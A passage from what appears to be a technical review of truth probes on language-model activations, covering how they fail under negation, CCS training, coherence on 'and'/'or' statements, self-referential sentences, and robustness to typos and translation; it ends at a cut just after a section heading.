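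w = (μ + t_G + t_P) − (μ − t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking, so take w = t_G + t_P. After subtracting μ from an activation, the score for an affirmative statement is

w·τ(t_G + t_P) = τ|t_G + t_P|²

which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. For a negated statement the score is

w·τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The terms that multiply t_G by t_P cancel, so this result holds whatever the angle between them. If t_G is longer, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones, though usually by a smaller margin than for affirmative statements. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the bracket is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. These three cases correspond to the aligned, perpendicular and opposed directions that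 Marks and Tegmark observed.

A probe trained by logistic regression also adjusts for other features, so it may not point exactly along t_G + t_P. It still has the same problem, because its training labels cannot separate t_G from t_P.

The remedy is to fit t_G on affirmative and negated statements together. Bürger and colleagues found the plane containing t_G and t_P in four models, Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and built a classifier that reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the classifier's truth direction is fitted by least squares to statements of both polarities, and a second direction comes from a logistic regression trained to predict whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The classifier labels a statement using its positions along these two directions. The second direction, which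 is not t_P, lets the cut-off between "true" and "false" move when a sentence is negated, which deals with the case where "not" raises or lowers every reading.

### The formula applied to a small model

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this picture in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He wrote each fact in four forms (true and false, affirmative and negated) and computed separate truth directions for the affirmative and the negated statements:

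t_A = average of true affirmative − average of false affirmative
t_N = average of true negated − average of false negated

Their sum points along t_G, and their difference points along t_P. He chose layer 14 using only the affirmative statements, and tested each probe on facts that were not in its training data.

A probe fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the same negated statements. The model's activations therefore did encode whether negated statements were true, and a single direction could extract this information, but fitting a probe to affirmative statements alone does not find that direction.

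The angle between t_A and t_N gives the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. Vicidomini measured its cosine as −0.415. By the formula, t_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and t_N = 2(t_G − t_P). If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, both sums have squared length 4(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), so

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

Writing r for |t_P|²/|t_G|², this becomes (1 − r)/(1 + r) = −0.415, which gives r = 1.415/0.585, or about 2.4. The polarity-dependent vector is then about 1.6 times as long as the general one. With |t_G|² set to 1, the formula predicts these scores:

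| Statement | Probe along t_G + t_P | Probe along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +3.4 | +1 |
| False, affirmative | −3.4 | −1 |
| True, negated | −1.4 | +1 |
| False, negated | +1.4 | −1 |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and a cosine of −0.415 would have an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated ones, but Vicidomini measured 0.079. This may be because true and false negated statements lie further apart than true and false affirmative ones, or because their scores are less spread out. If the distances differ, t_G and t_P are not exactly perpendicular and the ratio of 2.4 is only approximate. But t_P must still be the longer vector, because the cosine could not otherwise be negative, whatever the angle between them.

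Vicidomini also tried to find t_P without using labels for which statements were negated. He took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and computed the direction along which these differences were largest overall. At layer 15, that direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The formula predicts this too. The differences point along t_G + t_P for affirmative pairs and along t_G − t_P for negated ones, so in an even mixture the dominant direction is whichever of t_G and t_P is longer. A method that selects the direction of strongest contrast between true and false statements can therefore select the one that reverses under negation, even when its data include negations.

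### How many negated statements a probe needs

The same formula shows how far a few negated training examples help. Suppose a share q of the training statements is negated, and half of the statements of each polarity are true. A mass-mean probe then points along

w = t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

With no negated statements this is t_G + t_P, as before. When half are negated, t_P drops out and only t_G remains. In between, if the vectors are perpendicular, the score for a negated statement is

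τ(|t_G|² − (1 − 2q)|t_P|²)

With the ratio of 2.4 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the bracket stays negative until q reaches about 29%. Below that share, a mass-mean probe would still reverse on negated statements, even though its training data included some.

This helps to explain why Marks and Tegmark, who combined datasets of equal size, had more success than Levinstein and Herrmann. Including the extra training, the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negated facts were trained on 550 negated statements and roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% were negated. The calculation doesn't apply exactly to these probes, because they were neural networks with several layers, which can learn to reverse their output on negated statements, and because nobody has measured the lengths of t_G and t_P in LLaMA-30B at the layers Levinstein and Herrmann used. Still, the imbalance makes their second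 result weaker evidence that the model had no usable representation of truth for negated statements.

### Why CCS makes a different mistake

CCS, the method Burns and colleagues developed to train probes without labels, can train on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. Because these pairs contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, CCS should not reverse in the way described above. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on such pairs from the facts and companies datasets, and the probes still failed. They nearly minimized the CCS loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, since the scoring method keeps the better of two opposite labellings.

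The probes at layers 56 and 60 had learned to detect "not". About half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones were true, but the layer 56 probe gave the affirmative statements an average reading of 0.990 and the negated ones 0.012. At layer 60 the averages were 0.968 and 0.035. At layer 52 they were 0.389 and 0.601, so that probe had learned some other feature, which was no better at predicting truth.

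Inserting "not" into a statement flips the signs of both its truth value τ and its polarity p, so τ·p stays the same. A probe along t_P would therefore give both members of a pair the same reading, and their readings would add up to 1 only if both were 0.5. CCS penalizes readings of 0.5. But a probe for polarity gives each pair one high and one low reading, just as a probe for truth does, so the CCS loss cannot distinguish them. By contrast, a probe trained with labels on only affirmative statements cannot learn polarity, because polarity never varies in the training set, but it can learn t_P.

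Levinstein and Herrmann tried to hide the "not" from the probe by following the procedure of Burns and colleagues. They subtracted the average activation from the affirmative and negated groups separately and divided each by its standard deviation, but accuracy stayed low. One possible reason is that the probe for which they report detailed figures had a hidden layer of 100 neurons. After the subtraction, any linear score averages zero in both groups, but a nonlinear probe can use other differences between them. Marks and Tegmark got better results with linear CCS probes trained on pairs from `cities` and `neg_cities` and on pairs of number comparisons. On Spanish translations, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained with labels.

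Schouten and Bloem replaced the search that CCS performs with a calculation that has an exact solution. For each pair, the sum of the two activations represents what its members have in common, and the difference represents what distinguishes them. A useful direction w should make the common part small relative to the total variation along w. Finding such directions is an eigenvalue problem, a standard linear algebra calculation that scores and ranks directions by how well they meet this requirement. If several directions meet it well, the dataset has not isolated a single feature.

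This explains why the results of CCS can depend on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem ran it from 30 random starting points on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On city statements it was about 99% accurate every time. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. CCS was unreliable on the datasets that contained more than one contrasting feature.

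Schouten and Bloem then extended the calculation to truth and polarity together, to replicate the plane that Bürger and colleagues had described, and found three directions instead of two. The results are compatible. It takes three contrasts (τ, p and τ·p) to describe how the average activations of the four kinds of statement differ. The formula with t_G and t_P covers the two that involve truth, τ and τ·p, but leaves out p, the difference between affirmative and negated statements regardless of their truth. Bürger and colleagues add that difference back in their classifier by using the direction that predicts polarity.

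### Where in the model the reversal happens

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model, but whether a probe reverses can depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found a reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it was gone by the middle layers, where probes fitted to `cities` ranked the statements in `neg_cities` well. The early probes were already nearly perfect on affirmative statements, so testing them only on those would not have revealed the reversal.

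To explain the change, they measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along t_P and t_G. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and t_P's share was shrinking. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the formula, a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse on negated ones at layer 7, perform at chance on them at layer 12, and classify them correctly in the layers where t_G dominates. The measured AUROCs broadly match this prediction. For factual statements, the fitted truth directions also differed between early layers but were much more alike across later ones.

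Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture shows one stage of a transition in the model's processing, rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark's plots support this view, since the directions for `cities` and `neg_cities` in LLaMA-2-13B also went from opposed to perpendicular to aligned.

Their description of the early layers is less convincing. They write that probes there mainly capture sentence polarity and that the model has not yet computed the truth direction. But these probes separated true from false statements in `cities` almost perfectly, which a probe that captured only polarity could not do, because every statement in that dataset is affirmative. A better description is that the early activations represent whether the city and the country belong together, and that the model has not yet combined this with the "not".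 A match between city and country makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false.

On this account, an early-layer probe reads one input to the model's judgement about a negated sentence. The shares of variation make this plausible but don't prove it. A direct test would block the influence of "not" on the final token at particular layers and check whether the general truth direction still appeared.

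The formula is also incomplete. Together, t_P and t_G account for roughly half of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12, and the rest lies along directions that neither vector covers.

The depth at which the reversal ends also differs between models. Vicidomini found a nearly complete reversal at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, halfway through its 28 layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversal ended before the halfway point. Since Vicidomini chose his layer by performance on affirmative statements, a probe at a later layer of the same model might have done better on negations.

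### Is the model to blame, or the probe?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis more directly. They suspected that success under negation depends on the language model more than on the probe. For each of six subjects (animals, cities, element symbols, general facts, inventors and Spanish translations), they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them, unchanged, on negations of the same statements. They used mass-mean probes, small neural networks and two kinds of linear classifier on eight Llama models.

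| Models | Subjects on which the probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost identically from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues argue that a more sophisticated probe would therefore not have helped, and that the weaker models themselves lack a consistent representation of truth.

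Their experiment supports the first part of that argument better than the second. All four kinds of probe were trained only on affirmative statements, so none could separate t_G from t_P. If t_P was longer than t_G, all four would fail, even in a model with a usable general truth direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, would fail Bao and colleagues' test with an AUROC of 0.079, although t_G reaches 0.954 on the same statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on factual truth fail to detect it, but training on all the domains together yields a direction that works across them.

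The choice of layer may also affect the result. For each model, Bao and colleagues picked the layer where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The mixed result of four subjects out of six is roughly what one would expect at such a layer, where small differences between subjects can decide the outcome. A few layers later, the same model might have passed on all six.

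Their definition of success also does not distinguish guessing from reversal. Any AUROC above 0.5 counts as a success, so 0.49 and 0.02 both count as failures, although only 0.02 is a clear reversal of the kind that a long t_P would produce. Haller and colleagues also negated statements, but they retrained their probes afterwards, so their experiment could not detect a reversal.

At the layers tested, more capable models gave more consistent directions for affirmative and negated statements, just as larger models did for number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's plots. Thus t_G appears to grow relative to t_P as models improve. The relative length of the two vectors therefore depends on the model and the layer, as Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues each suggest. Whether it can make a probe reverse on negated statements depends on the probe's training data, as Bürger and colleagues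 hold.

Llama-2-7B failed on every subject. To determine whether the model or the training set was at fault, researchers could fit the formula's t_G to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements at every layer and test it on new subjects. If t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities, the failure would have come from training on affirmative statements alone. If no layer had such a direction, Bao and colleagues would be right that the model does not represent truth consistently, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

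## Do readings on compound statements fit the readings on their parts?

A probe's reading on a statement determines what its reading on the negation should be. When two statements are joined by "and" or "or", the readings on the parts only limit the reading on the whole to a range.

Suppose a probe gives 0.94 to "Lima is in Peru" and 0.90 to "Baghdad is in Iraq". *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) includes the rule that a sentence cannot be more probable than any sentence it entails. The conjunction "Lima is in Peru and Baghdad is in Iraq" entails both of its parts, so its reading should not exceed 0.90.

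The two readings imply a 0.06 chance that the statement about Lima is false and a 0.10 chance that the one about Baghdad is. The chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 0.16, so the lower limit on the probability that both are true is 0.84. Hess and Levine (2024) write the same condition as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1 in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*.

A disjunction is true whenever either part is true, so its reading should be at least as high as the higher of the two parts' readings. It should also be no higher than the sum of those readings, and no higher than 1.

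| Compound | Lowest coherent reading | Highest coherent reading | With p = 0.94 and q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | max(0, p + q − 1) | min(p, q) | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| A or B | max(p, q) | min(1, p + q) | 0.94 to 1 |

The right reading within each range depends on how the two facts are related. If they are independent, the conjunction should get 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85. The readings on the conjunction and the disjunction should also add up to p + q, so the disjunction should get about 0.99.

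Both ranges have the same width, which is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q. Here it is 0.06. If p and q are both 0.5, the reading can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for the conjunction and from 0.5 to 1 for the disjunction. The limits are therefore tight only when a probe is confident about the parts.

### Why correct sorting is a weaker test

Most experiments test only whether a probe ranks true compounds above false ones. A probe that gave 0.97 to the conjunction about Lima and Baghdad and 0.20 to every false conjunction would rank these sentences perfectly. But 0.97 is higher than the probe's reading on either part, so the readings could not all be probabilities.

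A probe can even score all true conjunctions above all false ones, and do the same for disjunctions, when its readings don't depend on whether the halves are joined by "and" or "or". This happens if its reading on a compound is the average of its readings on the two halves, and those readings are close to 1 for true halves and 0 for false ones. A true conjunction has two true halves and a false one has at most one, so the true ones score higher. True disjunctions also score higher than false ones, because they have at least one true half and false disjunctions have none.

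This probe would violate the limits. If its readings were 0.94 on "Lima is in Peru" and 0.10 on "Baghdad is in China", it would give their average, 0.52, to both the conjunction and the disjunction. The conjunction should get at most 0.10 and the disjunction at least 0.94. Ranking conjunctions and disjunctions in one list would also reveal the problem, since the true disjunction and the false conjunction would have the same reading.

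A probe that responded to only one half of a conjunction would also score well above chance. In Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions, each half is true about 71% of the time. A probe that classified the second half perfectly and ignored the first would be right about every true conjunction and about 59% of the false ones, giving an accuracy and an AUROC of 0.79 each.

A weakness of these limits is that two of them depend on the length of the probe's vector w. Suppose the scores w·h are 2.75 and 2.20 for the parts and 1.90 for the conjunction. The logistic function turns them into readings of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.87, which are coherent. Doubling w leaves every ranking unchanged but turns the readings into 0.996, 0.988 and 0.978, which puts the conjunction below the new lower limit of 0.984. The length of w depends partly on how heavily the probe's training penalizes large weights, so a violation of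 this kind may have little to do with the language model.

The upper limit for a conjunction and the lower limit for a disjunction avoid this problem because they only require the conjunction to score no higher than either part, and the disjunction no lower. But readings on the compounds and their parts must share a zero point. If researchers subtract one average activation from the conjunctions and another from the simple statements, they can still measure how well the probe separates true from false within each group, but they can't compare readings between the groups.

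### What the experiments on "and" and "or" found

Marks and Tegmark, Bürger et al., Bao et al., and Poulis et al. all tested how well probes sort compound statements into true and false. None of them tested whether the readings on those statements stayed within the limits set by the readings on their parts.

Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city statements to make 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false conjunctions separated along the directions in which the activations vary most, but at later layers than simple statements did. One would expect this order if the model works out the parts before combining them. They also included both sets among the datasets they used to measure transfer, which was generally high in the 13B and 70B models.

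Bürger and colleagues wrote conjunctions and disjunctions on several topics. Their general truth direction is meant to work for both affirmative and negated statements, and they fitted it only to simple statements. They reported that it also worked reasonably well on kinds of statements that were not in its training data.

Bao and colleagues adapted those sentences for a more detailed test. They trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about six subjects and applied them unchanged to conjunctions and disjunctions. The training data covered the facts in the compounds, so only the sentence form was new. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both forms for all six subjects. Results were better in more capable Llama models, and the probes also scored above 0.5 in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. However, a probe that responded to only one half of each compound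 could also score above 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. The original disjunctions used pronouns where the conjunctions repeated the subject in full, but Bao and colleagues removed this difference before testing, so it can't explain the gap. They suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

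The ambiguity of "or" might contribute to errors on disjunctions. "Either A or B" can imply that only one of the two is true, which would make a disjunction with two true halves false. But only about 17% of the true disjunctions in Marks and Tegmark's set have two true halves, so this could explain only a limited number of errors there. The other 83% have one true half and one false half, as do 83% of the false conjunctions. A probe with one cut-off can classify both groups correctly only if the activation reflects how the connecting word combines the halves.

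In a comparison of about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, trained on 18 datasets, probes trained on the city conjunctions transferred unusually well to other datasets. Training on conjunctions may steer a probe away from a narrower feature, such as correct recall of a single fact, and towards truth in general. Alternatively, the comparison may have put the other Marks and Tegmark datasets at a disadvantage, because it combined sets such as `cities` and `neg_cities` but left the conjunctions unpaired. In the 13B model, this kind of pairing can slightly reduce transfer to affirmative statements.

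Pairing can't fully explain the result, because the city disjunctions had no partner either and transferred poorly. Training one probe on `cities` alone and another on the conjunctions, with the same number of examples, would show how much the conjunctions contribute.

### Where composition stops working

Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require more steps than checking two facts. Their counting statements give the exact number of cities in a list that are in a given country, and the hardest version gives counts for two countries from a list of six cities. Their arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations, and the false answers are off by 1 to 10 so that they are not obviously wrong.

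A probe was trained on each task. The last column shows how much of the variation in the layer 25 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lay along that probe's direction.

| Task | Example | Variation along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that the city of Lima is in Peru and the city of Baghdad is in Iraq. | 29.3% |
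| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

A probe can work even when its direction accounts for little of the variation. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic separated true from false equations well with a direction that accounted for only 1% of it. But the direction is easier to miss when other features of the sentence vary far more.

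At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and conjunctions, but its performance dropped sharply on counting over longer lists. Results for lists of two cities are less clear, because the main text describes them as an exception on which the probe still works, while the appendix groups them with the low-transfer tasks.

A probe trained on two-city counting still scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, against 0.82 for one trained on those lists. Even when probes were trained and tested on the same task, AUROC fell from close to 1 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, then changed little for four and five. Poulis and colleagues' explanation is that with two cities, the model can check each one separately, as it would for a conjunction, instead of counting. The layers support this explanation, since the truth of two-city statements became readable in early to middle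 layers, as it did for simple facts, while the truth of longer counting statements became readable in late layers, as it did for arithmetic.

Counting also differs from conjunction in that making another part true can turn a true count false, which never happens with a conjunction. If Athens were in Germany, the five-city statement in the table would become false, because three of the cities would then be German. A direction that roughly tracked how many parts are true would therefore work for conjunctions and fail for exact counts. This could explain both results without the probe tracking the truth of the whole sentence, but nobody has tested it.

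A probe trained on arithmetic with one operation did worse on two operations and worse still on three. Even after training on two operations, AUROC on three stayed below 0.65. Transfer from arithmetic to facts was much better than transfer to arithmetic with more operations. The one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on single facts, negated facts and conjunctions at layer 25.

Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements are also longer, so they cannot rule out an effect of length. Their examples suggest that length alone doesn't explain the failure on counting. The conjunction in the table has 21 words and the five-city statement only 14, yet the single-fact probe worked on the conjunctions. If length were the main cause, performance should also have kept falling as the list grew from three cities to five. For arithmetic, the effects of length and difficulty are harder to separate,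 because every added operation lengthens the equation. Adding irrelevant words to one-operation equations would help distinguish them.

Another possibility is that the model fails to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues argue that a score of 0.82 on five-city lists shows that the model can do the task, but a probe with that score misranks about one in five pairs of true and false statements. They did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so some of these errors may be the model's miscounts, which an accurate probe of its beliefs should reproduce. For three-operation equations, the model may not have finished the calculation when it reaches the full stop. They found the same limits in all four models they tested, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters, and a larger model might handle more steps.

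### Measuring coherence over many statements

The limits for "and" and "or" each apply to one compound and its parts. Hess and Levine extend them to any set of related statements. They call a set of readings coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and they measure incoherence as the distance from the actual readings to the nearest coherent set.

A probe might give readings of 0.94 and 0.90 on two statements and 0.97 on their conjunction. The nearest coherent readings, measured by the sum of squared differences, are 0.94, 0.935 and 0.935. Two readings each move by 0.035, so the incoherence is 2 × 0.035², or 0.00245. The correction reduces the total squared error by at least that much, regardless of which statements are true. Hess and Levine cite a theorem that guarantees a similar gain in accuracy under every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

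For a statement and its negation, this measure is a constant multiple of the consistency loss in CCS, the method that trains probes without labels. Hess and Levine therefore propose to extend CCS. Researchers would train probes at several layers on many related statements, each in several wordings, and minimize the incoherence of all the readings taken together. Hess and Levine hypothesize that a model's beliefs, where it has any, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If probes for different heuristics could be made to agree, one might say the model has a belief about the statements. If not, it may have none, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics.

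Testing coherence on more statements would rule out some useless probes. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is coherent on A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". Adding "A and not B" makes it incoherent, because the readings on "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the reading on A. But a probe could still give 0.5 to every simple statement, 0.25 to every conjunction and 0.75 to every disjunction. Those readings are coherent because they match the probabilities of independent coin tosses, yet they depend only on the form of the sentence. Training would still need a term that rewards confidence, and Hess and Levine leave open which one to use.

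Checking a large set of statements together also tests more than checking them in pairs. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to each of "The meeting is in Lima", "The meeting is in Cusco" and "The meeting is in Arequipa", and 0 to the conjunction of any two. Each pair is coherent on its own, but three mutually exclusive claims cannot each have a probability of 0.5. Dies and colleagues checked pairs of statements when they found that probe readings needed only small adjustments to become coherent. They note that fitting one distribution to every statement at once would be a stronger test.

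Tests of this kind are more developed for models' outputs than for probes. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on ten related questions about each of 160 cases. Exactly one of three possible labels applied to each case. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. The sum of its probabilities for a label and that label's negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

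Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities missed coherence by 0.293 when taken from its first output token, but by only 0.122 when the model wrote them out. Some of the incoherence therefore depended on how the probabilities were extracted, and the same could be true of a probe. The outputs of a model built to give probabilities fall short of perfect coherence, so it would be unreasonable to expect it from probe readings.

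Researchers also disagree about whether every model ought to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model trained only to predict text has no obligation to obey the laws of probability, since its internal states are correct if they help with prediction. The paper holds that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness does have this obligation. On this view, incoherent probe readings on a base model such as Llama-3.1-8B reveal no fault in the model. The incoherence would still be a reason not to treat the readings as degrees of belief.

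### Sentences about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. The argument follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth. Jansma applies a truth probe to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe labels it false and false if the probe labels it true, so the probe is wrong either way.

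Readings between 0 and 1 can be consistent for some self-referential sentences, but not all. For "This sentence is not true", a reading of x implies that the reading should be 1 − x, and the two agree at x = 0.5. No reading is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". A reading below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so it should get 1, while a reading of 0.5 or more makes it false, so it should get 0.

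Jansma also tried paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 examples. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores on the paradoxical ones followed no sensible pattern. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

The argument matters little for ordinary factual statements such as "Lima is in Peru", because it applies only to sentences that refer to the probe's own output. A probe could still be right about every city, animal and sum in the standard test sets. Despite the title, the argument is not specific to directions, since it works equally well against a nonlinear probe or any other procedure that English can describe. Jansma accepts that truth probes remain useful and points out that similar results have not seriously hindered mathematics. A more practical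 concern is that his probe made errors on ordinary sentences, all of them about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

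## Do readings survive paraphrase and changes of prompt?

Paraphrase is in principle the simplest stability test, since the reading should stay the same, but paraphrases are harder to produce in bulk than negations. A program can insert "not" into thousands of sentences, while no simple rule rewords a sentence and reliably keeps its meaning. Haller and colleagues mention this difficulty when they discuss their reliance on mechanical changes such as typos. Other researchers have kept the statement unchanged and varied the text around it, for example by adding a question before it or small talk after it.

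### Typos, word order and unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues asked whether models separate true from false statements less well as the text becomes less like their training data. They tested ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. One was True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements. The others were MMLU, OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For these three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers.

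They altered the text in five ways:

- typos, with one to five characters changed, deleted or inserted at random
- stray punctuation marks, inserted every 5 to 25 characters
- inverted word order in the style of the film character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation, with the truth label reversed
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version, they trained a new linear probe and a new non-linear probe (a small neural network). They also showed the model six worked examples, asked it whether each statement was correct, and used the probability it assigned to "correct" as a score.

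To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. The product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 1/√0.01 = 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The OLMo models' training text is public, so this measure could be checked against it. Versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in the training text, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency.

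Haller and colleagues then fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less familiar. On True-False, both probes and the model's own answers started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the model's own answers, although the appendix swaps the two probes' figures. The non-linear probe's slope was much steeper on MMLU, at −1.76.

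These slopes are hard to compare across datasets and models. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a slope between two variables that both have a standard deviation of 1 equals their correlation, which cannot be below −1, so these slopes must use some other scale. If they are per unit of perplexity, they depend on how much perplexity rises. Suppose typos lower AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80 in two models, but raise perplexity by 60 in the first and by 20 in the second. The slope would be three times as steep in the second model, even though AUROC fell by the same amount in both.

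The results for individual MMLU subjects look partly like an effect of this kind. Professional medicine had the lowest perplexity, 5.0, and the steepest slope, −2.25. Moral disputes had the highest perplexity, 21.0, and a slope of only −0.44. Haller and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily learn familiar subjects more robustly, but the scale may account for some of the difference in slope.

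A flat slope can mislead too, because it could come from a robust probe or from one that never rose above chance. The Gemma-3 models had the flattest slopes, at −0.07 for the non-linear probe on True-False in the 4-billion-parameter model. For the linear probe, several Gemma-3 slopes were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, so AUROC barely changed from one version to the next. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 before they changed anything.

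AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity when statements contained typos, stray punctuation or inverted word order. Negation and translation did not fit this pattern. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes, which supports the view that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones because of their training data. The model's own answers, however, got worse on negated statements.

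Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as perplexity measures it can't explain the whole drop in AUROC. One possible reason perplexity didn't rise is that the tokenizer splits French and Spanish words into more pieces than English ones. The later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity per token even when the sentence as a whole is less familiar.

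### Can damaged text test what a model believes?

Having retrained their probes, Haller and colleagues attribute the drop to the models. They conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on the exact form of a statement. The models may instead encode the facts but fail to interpret the damaged sentences. Five typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable, and one wrong letter can change the claim, as when "Iran" becomes "Iraq".

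Haller and colleagues ran a related check, but it leaves this question open. They kept only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly and found that AUROC fell about as steeply as on the full set, with a slope of −0.67 for the non-linear probe compared with −0.53. But the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, so the check shows only that it knew the facts, not that it could still read the questions once they were altered. A better check would be to ask the model to write out each damaged sentence correctly and keep only those it could restore. If true and false statements were still hard to separate, poor reading could not be the cause.

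The result for inverted word order is harder to explain in this way, because every word stays intact. Inversion is also the closest of the five changes to a paraphrase. But inverted sentences are rare in ordinary English, so the result is weak evidence of how readings change under everyday rewordings such as "Lima is a Peruvian city".

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model, the slope on True-False was −1.53 for the non-linear probe and −0.98 for the linear one, but only −0.37 for the model's own answers. All three slopes use the same perplexities, so they can be compared directly. The model's answers held up much better on altered text than the probes did, which suggests that the model kept information about truth that the probes failed to recover. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's own answers deteriorated faster than the probes, so even a probe that tracked the model's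 beliefs perfectly should have deteriorated.

The probes may have missed information because of the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues tried six layers for most models, picked the one that worked best on the original statements, and used it for every altered version. A model might need more layers to process a misspelt or inverted sentence, just as it needs more layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. If so, performance would drop at the original layer because the information appears later, and a probe at a later layer could recover some of the loss.

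### A paraphrase test on fine-tuned models

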